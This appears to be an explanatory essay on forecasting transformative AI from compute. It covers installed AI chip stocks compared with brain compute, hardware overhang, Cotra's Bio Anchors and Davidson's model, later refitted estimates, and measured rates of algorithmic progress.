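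Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200s in the first quarter of 2025, equivalent to 1.3 million H100s, at $37,000 each for revenue of about $19 billion. Nvidia sometimes publishes figures that can be used to check such estimates. For example, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and its relatives) by October 2025. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the median. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips.

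The count covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out ordinary processors, phones and games consoles, so it is much narrower than the novel's "installed processing power". The choice of which chips to count is partly subjective. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, counts any chip at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips. This causes little error while the stock is growing fast, because chips from the last two years make up most of it, but the error would grow if sales levelled off.

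By the end of 2025 companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This figure does not measure growth in the installed stock. The estimate also depends on the starting year. A fit made in January 2026 to data starting in 2022 gave 3.3-fold annual growth, doubling every seven months, because it included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. A series for Nvidia alone that starts in 2019 gives 2.3-fold annual growth.

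When sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, since recent sales make up most of it. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes a year or two to slow to the same rate. If sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level, the stock would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027.

### When the chips would match all human brains

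The natural threshold for total installed computing power worldwide is the combined computing power of all human brains. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as an H100, matching the brains of all 8 billion or so people would take one H100-equivalent per person. Carlsmith's main estimate ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, which would require between one H100 per hundred people and a hundred H100s per person.

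The table gives the year in which the stock would reach each level. The first two growth rates are close to recent ones. The third assumes that spending stays at its 2025 level and only chip performance per dollar improves, by a factor of 1.49 a year. All three projections leave out chip retirements, which would most delay the later dates in the last column.

| FLOP/s per brain | H100-equivalents needed | Sales grow 3× a year | Sales grow 2.5× a year | Sales grow 1.49× a year |
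|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 80 million | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10^15 | 8 billion | 2031 | 2032 | 2039 |
| 10^17 | 800 billion | 2035 | 2037 | 2050 |

The uncertainty about the brain moves the crossing date by ten years at 2.5-fold growth and by more than twenty with flat spending. Counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed of the chips, but makes every date in the fourth column only about nine months earlier.

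*Accelerando* contains a related milestone that is easier to justify than 1 MIPS per gram. The narrator expects machines to overtake babies as the main source of new processing power. About 130 million babies are born each year, and companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the new chips therefore added a tenth as much computing power as the new brains. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips would match the brains around the start of 2028. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, the crossover came in about 2023, and at 10^17 it would come around 2033. Someone looking for a turning point could make a case for any of these dates, especially 2023, because it followed the release of ChatGPT.

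### Why a total might matter

There is a reasonable causal argument for caring about the total. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so the number of copies at work depends mainly on the computing power available to run them. If the stock runs at C operations per second, the chips reach a fraction u of their rated speed, and each copy needs b operations per second, then the number of copies is

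N = uC/b.

More chips can run more copies of a model, which can do more work, including AI research. They also allow more experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. Progress in AI comes partly from trying many variations at small scale and keeping the ones that work, so a larger stock of chips should speed up progress even if no single model gets larger.

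Suppose the copies can replace human researchers, and N of them join H people of equal ability who work on AI. While N is much smaller than H, the copies make little difference. Once N is much larger, research effort grows as fast as the stock of chips, far faster than universities can train people. This gives a causal reason to treat the point where N equals H as a threshold, though the change would be gradual. For the copies' share of the work to rise from 10% to 90%, N has to grow 81-fold, which takes nearly five years if N grows 2.5-fold a year.

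The relevant H is the number of AI researchers, assumed here to be a round 100,000, not the population of the world. Matching them at 10^15 FLOP/s each would take 100,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than were sold in the first quarter of 2023 alone. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s each, it would take 10 million, which the installed stock passed during 2025. If brain-equivalent hardware were all that mattered, the world's AI research force should have doubled by then. It didn't because there was no software able to do a researcher's whole job, and adding computing power doesn't by itself produce such software.

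A further step in the argument is feedback. Machine researchers can make AI software more efficient, so that each copy needs less computing power, which yields more machine researchers. Economists' models of research suggest a simple form for this. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that the number of machine researchers is uAC/b. Its growth rate is then

growth of A = k × (uAC/b)^λ × A^(−β),

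where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, β measures how much harder each improvement is than the last, and k is a constant. With the hardware held fixed, growth is proportional to A^(λ−β). It accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

The stock C multiplies the growth rate but does not affect whether growth accelerates. Doubling the stock raises the rate by a factor of 2^λ, whether the world has a million chips or a billion. So a forecaster who believes in runaway progress needs evidence about λ and β. The model contains no critical value of C, but the total is still worth tracking because a larger stock would make any runaway faster.

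There could still be a threshold if research had a minimum scale, for example if a useful research programme needed some fixed number of experiments before it produced anything. That minimum would need its own evidence, and there is little reason to expect a count of human brains to provide it.

### Hardware overhang

Total installed computing power also matters if there is a hardware overhang, in which the chips are in place before the software. The jump in capability then comes when someone writes the program, and its size depends on how much hardware is already installed.

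This estimate assumes that each copy of the software needs 10^15 FLOP/s and, for simplicity, that every chip is available at full speed. The chips installed at the end of 2025 could then have run 20 million copies of software as capable as a human worker. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the installed chips could run about 345 million copies at the end of 2028 and about 2.2 billion at the end of 2030. Delaying the software's arrival by five years, from 2025 to 2030, would therefore make the sudden increase in workers about a hundred times larger. Total installed computing power would match that of all human brains in 2032, but the size of the increase doesn't depend on reaching that level. Software that arrived earlier might still transform the economy with fewer than 8 billion copies. If it didn't arrive until 2045, matching all human brains in 2032 would not have caused such a transformation.

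Training adds to the effect because it takes far more computing power than running a single copy. In theory, the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could run 1.6 million copies of it at 10 tokens a second each, or 160,000 at 100 tokens a second. Real clusters would run fewer, but a developer that trained a human-level system this way would own enough hardware to run a large workforce of copies as soon as training finished.

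The jump could still be much smaller than these numbers imply. The first system with a new ability may need a long time and many attempts for each task. If it used 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain estimate, the whole stock of 2025 could have run only 20,000 copies. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so the jump would be spread over a year or more as the software improved. Chips are also busy with other work, and their owners would switch only once they found the new use more profitable.

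The main disagreement is over whether hardware can get far ahead of software. An overhang builds up if researchers find the crucial ideas by thinking, at a pace that depends little on their hardware. If they find ideas mostly by running large experiments, new software tends to appear soon after the chips that made it possible, and the gap stays small. The history in the previous section gives some support to both views. Supercomputers passed estimates of the brain's computing power in 2005 without human-level AI following, which looks like an overhang, but modern language models came from training on far more hardware than anyone had used for AI at that time. If that training was necessary, better software alone would not have produced human-level AI on the machines of 2005.

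### Memory, utilisation and power

H100-equivalents don't account for memory. To produce each token, a language model has to read its parameters from memory, which can limit its speed long before arithmetic does. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic at the same speed, although it has about 75% more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the H200 made up about 85% of Nvidia's Hopper shipments by early 2025. The total in H100-equivalents therefore barely reflects a large change in how useful the installed chips are for running models.

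Counting memory instead of arithmetic could also change the brain comparison. Suppose, crudely, that each of a brain's 10^14 synapses stores one byte. The brain then holds 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 H100s. The world's chips would need 500,000 times their 2025 memory to match all human brains. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they would reach that in about 2040, compared with 2032 for arithmetic at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Nobody knows how many bytes a synapse stores or how much of a brain's storage a machine would need, but arithmetic is not obviously the right measure.

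Utilisation causes a smaller and more predictable error. The chip totals assume peak speed, whereas the brain estimates count operations the brain actually performs. If chips reach 40% of their peak speed, every crossing comes one year later at 2.5-fold annual growth. Allowing three to six months for installation adds about another three to seven months.

Power is a harder constraint. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Eight billion H100-equivalents with the efficiency of a B200 would draw 3.8 terawatts. Data centres use roughly twice the rated power of their chips, so the total would be 7.6 terawatts, about twice the world's average electricity output. The 2032 crossing therefore requires much more efficient chips, a huge expansion of power generation, or both. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, the power needed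 is a hundred times larger and far exceeds all the energy humanity uses. Efficiency is improving, since the B200 needs about a third less power per operation than the H100, but the later dates in the table depend on many more improvements like this.

The same problem arises sooner for single machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Its builders would have to deliver that much power to one site or link several sites well enough to train one model across them.

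### Divided ownership

No single developer can use all of the installed computing power. At the end of 2025, five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and much of it went to work that has little to do with the most advanced models. Meta needs a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google sets aside about half of its machine-learning capacity for its cloud business. OpenAI, which probably used more than any other developer, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the chips in operation.

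The chips are also spread across many places. Amazon's campus in Indiana, one of the largest sites, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Anthropic's computing power at that time, around 3% of the running stock. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest sites are growing somewhat faster than total sales, though from a small share of the total.

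If one developer had controlled all 16 million running H100-equivalents for 100 days, each at 40% of a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, it could have done about 5×10^28 FLOP of training. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 100 times less. The gap exists because the chips have different owners, are in different places and are also used for other work. It is as large as the gap between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power.

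That gap has let leading developers grow faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers that together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's stock, and fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Growth in the world total would then directly limit how fast the largest training runs could grow.

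## Forecasts from the training compute that human-level AI would need

The best-known compute forecast of the early 2020s extrapolates the size of the largest training run, not the world's stock of chips. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer could first afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

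Brain estimates like Moravec's and Carlsmith's give the computing speed needed to run a human-level model, but training one takes far more compute. Scott Alexander writes in his review *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the kind of computer that runs GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have needed tens to hundreds of years to train it. Cotra therefore had to estimate the total compute needed for training from the speed of a brain.

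### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started with Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, after comparing evolved systems with engineered ones and deciding that AI would probably be less efficient than a brain. Her model therefore does 10^16 operations per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second (for text, three or four words). Each parameter accounts for about 10 of those operations, which implies 10^15 parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. To find how much data such a network needs, she used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of earlier training runs. The result, as Alexander summarises it, is

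training compute = H × 10^30 FLOP.

H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for predicting the next word, but might take years for running a company. Cotra considered H the largest uncertainty in the report and used a short range (1 to 1,000 seconds), a medium range (1,000 to a million) and a long range (a million to a billion). The middle of the medium range on a logarithmic scale is about 30,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours, which gives 3×10^34 FLOP.

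Cotra also used three other comparisons, or anchors. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for the 10^9 seconds it takes to reach adulthood does 10^24 operations. That is barely more than GPT-3's training run, so Cotra thought it far too low and adjusted it to a median of about 10^28. For evolution, she multiplied the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal, roughly the speed of a nematode worm's nervous system, to get 10^41 operations. The last anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5×10^8, but a horizon of years, because a genome's fitness is clear only after the animal has lived.

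The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's summary of the report, and the weights come from Alexander's review. Epoch AI instead gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. The last column is a rough calculation from her cost assumptions, which follow.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Year affordable |
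|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% | 2038 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2043 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | After 2100 |

### When a developer could afford it

Cotra assumed that the training compute required would fall over time and the amount developers could afford would rise. In her model, better algorithms halve the requirement roughly every two to three years, until it is two to five orders of magnitude lower, depending on the anchor. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest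 economy's GDP.

On these assumptions, $1 billion buys 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025. By then the medium-horizon requirement has dropped to about 5×10^33 FLOP, 13 million times as much. The gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 a year at first, then more slowly as algorithmic progress reaches its limit, and disappears around 2043.

Cotra's overall median was later, at 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She used a wide probability distribution around each anchor, and about 22% of the total probability fell after 2100. She put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about 8%. She thought the calculation probably overstated the chance of very early dates, since obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and understated the chance of AI by later dates, because researchers would by then have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

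The result looked stable. When Alexander changed most of the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress, the median moved only to about 2065. However, several of his changes pushed in opposite directions, so we can infer little from the small shift about how much any one of them matters.

### Davidson's model of the approach to full automation

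Cotra did not model AI helping with AI research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this in a 2023 model, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

Davidson mainly wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of the tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. He counted an AI as able to do a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year of making that a priority. In the default settings, full automation takes 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the 20% level takes about four orders of magnitude less. Davidson was very unsure of this gap in effective compute and allowed for anything from one to nine orders of magnitude.

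Crossing four orders of magnitude takes ten years at the 2.5-fold annual growth in the original settings. Davidson expected it to take about three. One reason is that investors pay for much larger training runs once AI is visibly useful. The other is that AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms.

He gave a rough calculation for the second effect. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so that a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If each doubling is 100 times harder by the time human-level AI exists, the next one would take 4 million researcher-years. A developer that trained its system with 10^32 FLOP over four months could use a tenth of that hardware to run about 100 million copies at 10^16 FLOP/s each, and they would finish that doubling within a month.

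This assumes that the copies can do everything the researchers did. Before that point, the remaining human tasks hold the work back. Davidson represented this with a standard economic formula in which a parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace another, and he set it at −0.5. In a simple version, AI does a share a of the tasks without limit, and nobody moves from those tasks to the others. Output can then rise by at most

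(1 − a)^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − a)^2.

With 20% of tasks automated, the speedup is at most a factor of 1.6. The limit rises to 4 at 50% and 100 at 90%, so most of the acceleration comes when few tasks are left for humans. This is a forecast of a trend break, but where the break falls depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. Compute affects the forecast only through an assumed curve relating FLOP to that share.

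### Which assumptions held

Alexander's retrospective compares these forecasts with a 2025 update by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, by Alexander's account, but it grew 10.7×. The measured figure combines 3.6× more physical compute with 3.0× better algorithms. The expected figure is less certain, because Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5× a year and Crox also gives 2.5× for Davidson's original settings. With either figure, both forecasters expected much slower growth than occurred.

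The forecasts of spending and the price of compute were good. Cotra's assumptions imply a training run of 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025, close to the 5×10^26 that xAI used for Grok 4 that year. But this comparison tests only the period of fast growth in her spending forecast. She assumed that growth would slow to 1.4× a year after 2025, while Epoch AI recently estimated that the cost of training grows 3.5× a year.

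Cotra's forecast was furthest off on algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year but which was measured at 200%. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought a transformative model would be harder to improve than performance on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Alexander thinks the study led her to underestimate progress because image recognition had become an easy task, with most of the gains already made.

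He also writes that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. That is true only if one also removes Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains. For the medium-horizon anchor, the limit was about three orders of magnitude, which progress at 3× a year from 2020 would reach by 2026. After that, affordability depends only on money and chip prices, and the forecast date is still about 2043.

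Without the ceiling, the anchors imply early dates. If algorithms improved 3× a year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If that figure grows 10.7× a year, it reaches the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium one in late 2030 and the long one in 2033. Reaching the medium anchor would take about 4×10^29 FLOP of physical compute, within the range that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030 in a 2024 study. Reaching the long one would take about 10^31 FLOP, above that range.

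Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives full automation in about 2030. The new growth rates account for only about half of the change from Davidson's date, though Alexander attributes the change to them. Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP. To get the lower figure, he guessed that the models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, and used Davidson's estimate of how much more would be needed to go from 2.5% to 100%.

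| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's date of 2030 is an average across scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035, some of which assume that growth slows. The growth rates are measured, but the 2.5% is a judgement that he admits is hard to ground in data. Changing the level alone moved the date more than changing the growth rates alone, so the agreement with other recent forecasts depends heavily on the less well-supported of his two corrections.

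The original report also understated its uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra used single values rather than distributions for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

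Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected human-level AI much sooner than Cotra did, rejected her method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and artificial systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too, once shipyards can build them as large as the Moon.

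Yudkowsky also doubted that a multiplier can represent progress in algorithms. If efficiency doubles three or four times in ten years, a decade of better algorithms has the same effect as 8 to 16 times as much computing power. So he challenged anyone to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, with 8 to 16 times its compute and only the methods of 2006. Researchers in 2006 were just learning to train networks more than a few layers deep, and it's hard to believe that 16 times the hardware would have made up for what they didn't yet know.

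Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how developers would build transformative AI. Cotra had estimated how much compute it would take to scale up the methods of 2020 to the level of a brain, without predicting that developers would do this. Her estimate is a soft upper limit, because developers will use a method that needs less compute if they find one. Finding such a method would not refute her claim, which is that the estimated compute is sufficient.

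This answers the objection that AI won't resemble a brain, but not the one about Go. The anchor is an upper limit only if the algorithms of 2020 would work at 10^34 FLOP. If adding compute stopped improving their performance well before that, no amount of it would be enough.

Events have supported Cotra on this point so far. Alexander finds that scaling laws have mostly held since 2020 and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. He still credits Yudkowsky for his view on timing. Yudkowsky had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first, so AI would arrive early either way.

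Critics of the retrospective reply that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, although they concede that the shift doesn't quite feel like a new paradigm. They estimate that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander sees the same change as a bend in one trend, too small to matter over a dozen orders of magnitude. That seems right for the forecast date, but models that improve by using more compute after training are still a problem for any threshold stated in training FLOP.

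### How much the choice of anchor mattered

Alexander reports that the choice of anchors hardly affected the result. The median barely changes if one drops every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out.

That applies to the average, but choosing a different single anchor would have moved the date, from 2038 with the short horizon to 2055 with the long one in the table above. The level matters less now only because growth is faster. At 10.7× a year, an error of one order of magnitude moves the crossing date by about a year.

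The critics consider the cancellation a bad sign. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same quantity with independent errors, or when each option could plausibly be right. In their view, neither condition holds for a count of all the operations in the nervous systems of ancient worms, because it has no bearing on how hard it is to build AI. They argue that someone who includes such a number should be trusted less on the others. They also think Cotra's defenders mistake the easy part of the forecast for the hard part. Anyone can extrapolate the growth of compute, they say, but the hard part was estimating how much AI would need, and she got that badly wrong.

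The last claim goes beyond the evidence. Only the lifetime anchor, at 10^28 FLOP, lies below the effective compute of the largest known runs, and those runs have not produced anything like an industrial revolution so far. This counts against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. Nobody has yet trained a model at the compute levels where she put most of the weight. Crox's lower figure is also a forecast, and if transformative AI did arrive in 2030, the compute used might be close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

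Alexander counts one anchor as refuted because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and were handling tasks of several hours when he wrote. But those figures measure the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a change to the model is an improvement. A model can learn from feedback on single words and still write a long program, so success at longer tasks is, if anything, a reason to take the short horizon more seriously.

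### A level derived from text prediction

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to set the level without using the brain at all. Its Direct Approach starts from the idea that a model whose scientific papers an expert can't tell from real ones could probably do science. A scaling law then gives the compute needed. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the average prediction error per token is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

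where A and B are constants and E is the unpredictability of human text that no model can remove. The smaller L − E is, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI requires this to take about the length of a scientific paper, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and assumes that human judges need about 53 times as much text as a perfect one. With the middle of that interval and a judge who wants to be 90% sure, the formula implies roughly 10^15 parameters and 10^34 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

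The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the inputs to the estimate are so uncertain. In this formula, compute rises with about the 6.5th power of text length, so uncertainty about length alone spreads the compute estimate over 13 orders of magnitude, as wide as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. The factor of 53 comes from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, who call it perhaps the most subjective number in the calculation.

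Epoch AI then treated the result as an upper limit, since there may be ways to automate reasoning with less compute than imitating human text requires. It moved the distribution closer to 10^25 FLOP, so that 10^34 became about 10^31. It also shifted the distribution because runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. With default settings, the median date was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance of a date after 2084. Epoch AI presented this as what a well-informed extrapolation would give and did not endorse it as an overall forecast.

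### Levels refitted to current models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimates the required compute from the performance of existing models instead of the biological comparison. Its milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The group estimated how the horizon grows with effective compute, guessed the horizon an automated coder would have, and calculated the effective compute needed to reach it.

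By 2026 they were dissatisfied with this. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about whether the growth of horizons speeds up as models improve. The group added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company and the amount by which AI speeds up software engineers. It prefers the speed-up. If AI makes engineers U times as fast and U − 1 doubles every d months, the time until the speed-up reaches a required value U* is

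d × log2((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the current speed-up at 2×, the doubling time at five months and the required speed-up at 20×. With these values, the required speed-up is reached 21 months after mid-2026, in early 2028. The starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04× and 1.2×. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4× in an internal survey in April 2026. The forecast changes to 33 months with a starting value of 1.2× and to 13 months with 4×.

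Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced such choices. Cotra's forecast seemed to have the same kind of support. Alexander noted at the time that four of her six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was also close, at 2052, and a survey of AI researchers gave 2062. Most forecasts have since moved to much earlier dates.

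The formula for the speed-up has no term for FLOP. The group's full model converts the answer back into effective compute, which lets it account for slower data-centre construction or AI helping with research. But effective compute is defined by performance, since an algorithm counts as three times as efficient if it reaches the same capability with a third of the compute. In the group's current version, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The required compute therefore largely restates the required capability, and the forecasters now doubt that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do.

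A level that forecasters refit in this way is not a fixed threshold. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor stays at 3×10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so if developers crossed it without getting transformative AI, that would be evidence against it. When a refitted level fails, forecasters raise it. They are right to use new data, and their dates may well be more accurate as a result, but those dates mostly test whether a trend in capability continues, rather than whether a compute threshold holds. The threshold would regain some meaning if successive refits settled on the same number, but so far they have not. Crox's revision alone changed the requirement in Davidson's model by a factor of 5,000, two years after Davidson published the model.

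## How better algorithms and longer reasoning move the threshold

A forecaster who found exactly the right compute level for some capability would still have to keep lowering it, because developers keep learning to get the same results from less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. If it divides the required compute by a each year, a capability that needs C*(0) FLOP at the start needs

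C*(t) = C*(0) / a^t

after t years. Take a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Three years later it needs 10^25/27, or about 4×10^23 FLOP, if a is 3. If a is 6, it needs 10^25/216, or about 5×10^22.

Forecasters often keep the threshold fixed and adjust the compute instead. In this notation, effective compute after t years is a^t × C(t), where C(t) is physical compute. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year, effective compute grows by g × a, and the crossing comes after

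t = ln(C*/C0) / (ln g + ln a)

years. At 4× a year for physical compute, the 6.6-year wait for a 10,000-fold increase shrinks to 3.7 years if a is 3 and 2.9 years if a is 6.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues review the early measurements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an average efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. This result led Cotra to expect slow progress. In 2024, a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. That averages about 2.5× a year, though people usually quote the study's rate as 3×.

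Newer work covers more capable models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then related the score S to training compute F:

S = k ln F + b.

Here k is how much the score rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained the models within each family in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F each year by

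a = exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The range around this estimate runs from 1× to 50×, mostly because k is uncertain and small differences in an exponent have large effects. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of about 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20×, with only four models in each family. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

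*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the AI safety organisation MIRI, measures progress more directly. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, it lists the models that used less training compute than any earlier model to reach it. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly gain. Repeating this for a series of scores produced a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

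The average depends heavily on one score level, where six models released within seven months imply a gain of 30,000× a year. Without that level, the average falls to about 25×. MIRI's final estimate was about 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. When the MIRI author reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data, but he agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress.

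In September 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that scored about 65 on the index after an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. The MIRI analysis included a forecast that within a year some model would match that score with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, and in the same exchange Shah predicted 3×10^23. If the training compute needed for that score fell threefold in a year, it would be 1.3×10^24 FLOP. That figure is outside Shah's 80% interval but inside MIRI's, which is so wide that slow progress could hardly refute the forecast.

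### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. The main estimate from Ho and colleagues concerns the frontier, meaning how much the most capable models improve because of better methods. Catch-up is probably faster because followers can train on the output of existing models. Training a small model to imitate a larger one, known as distillation, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, though DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, while MIRI included them.

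The frontier rate helps to estimate when a capability first appears, since nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet. After that, the catch-up rate determines how long the capability continues to require a given number of FLOP.

The studies also differ in what they count as capability and which stages of training they cover. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. A method that improves reasoning can raise a benchmark score without making the model better at predicting text.

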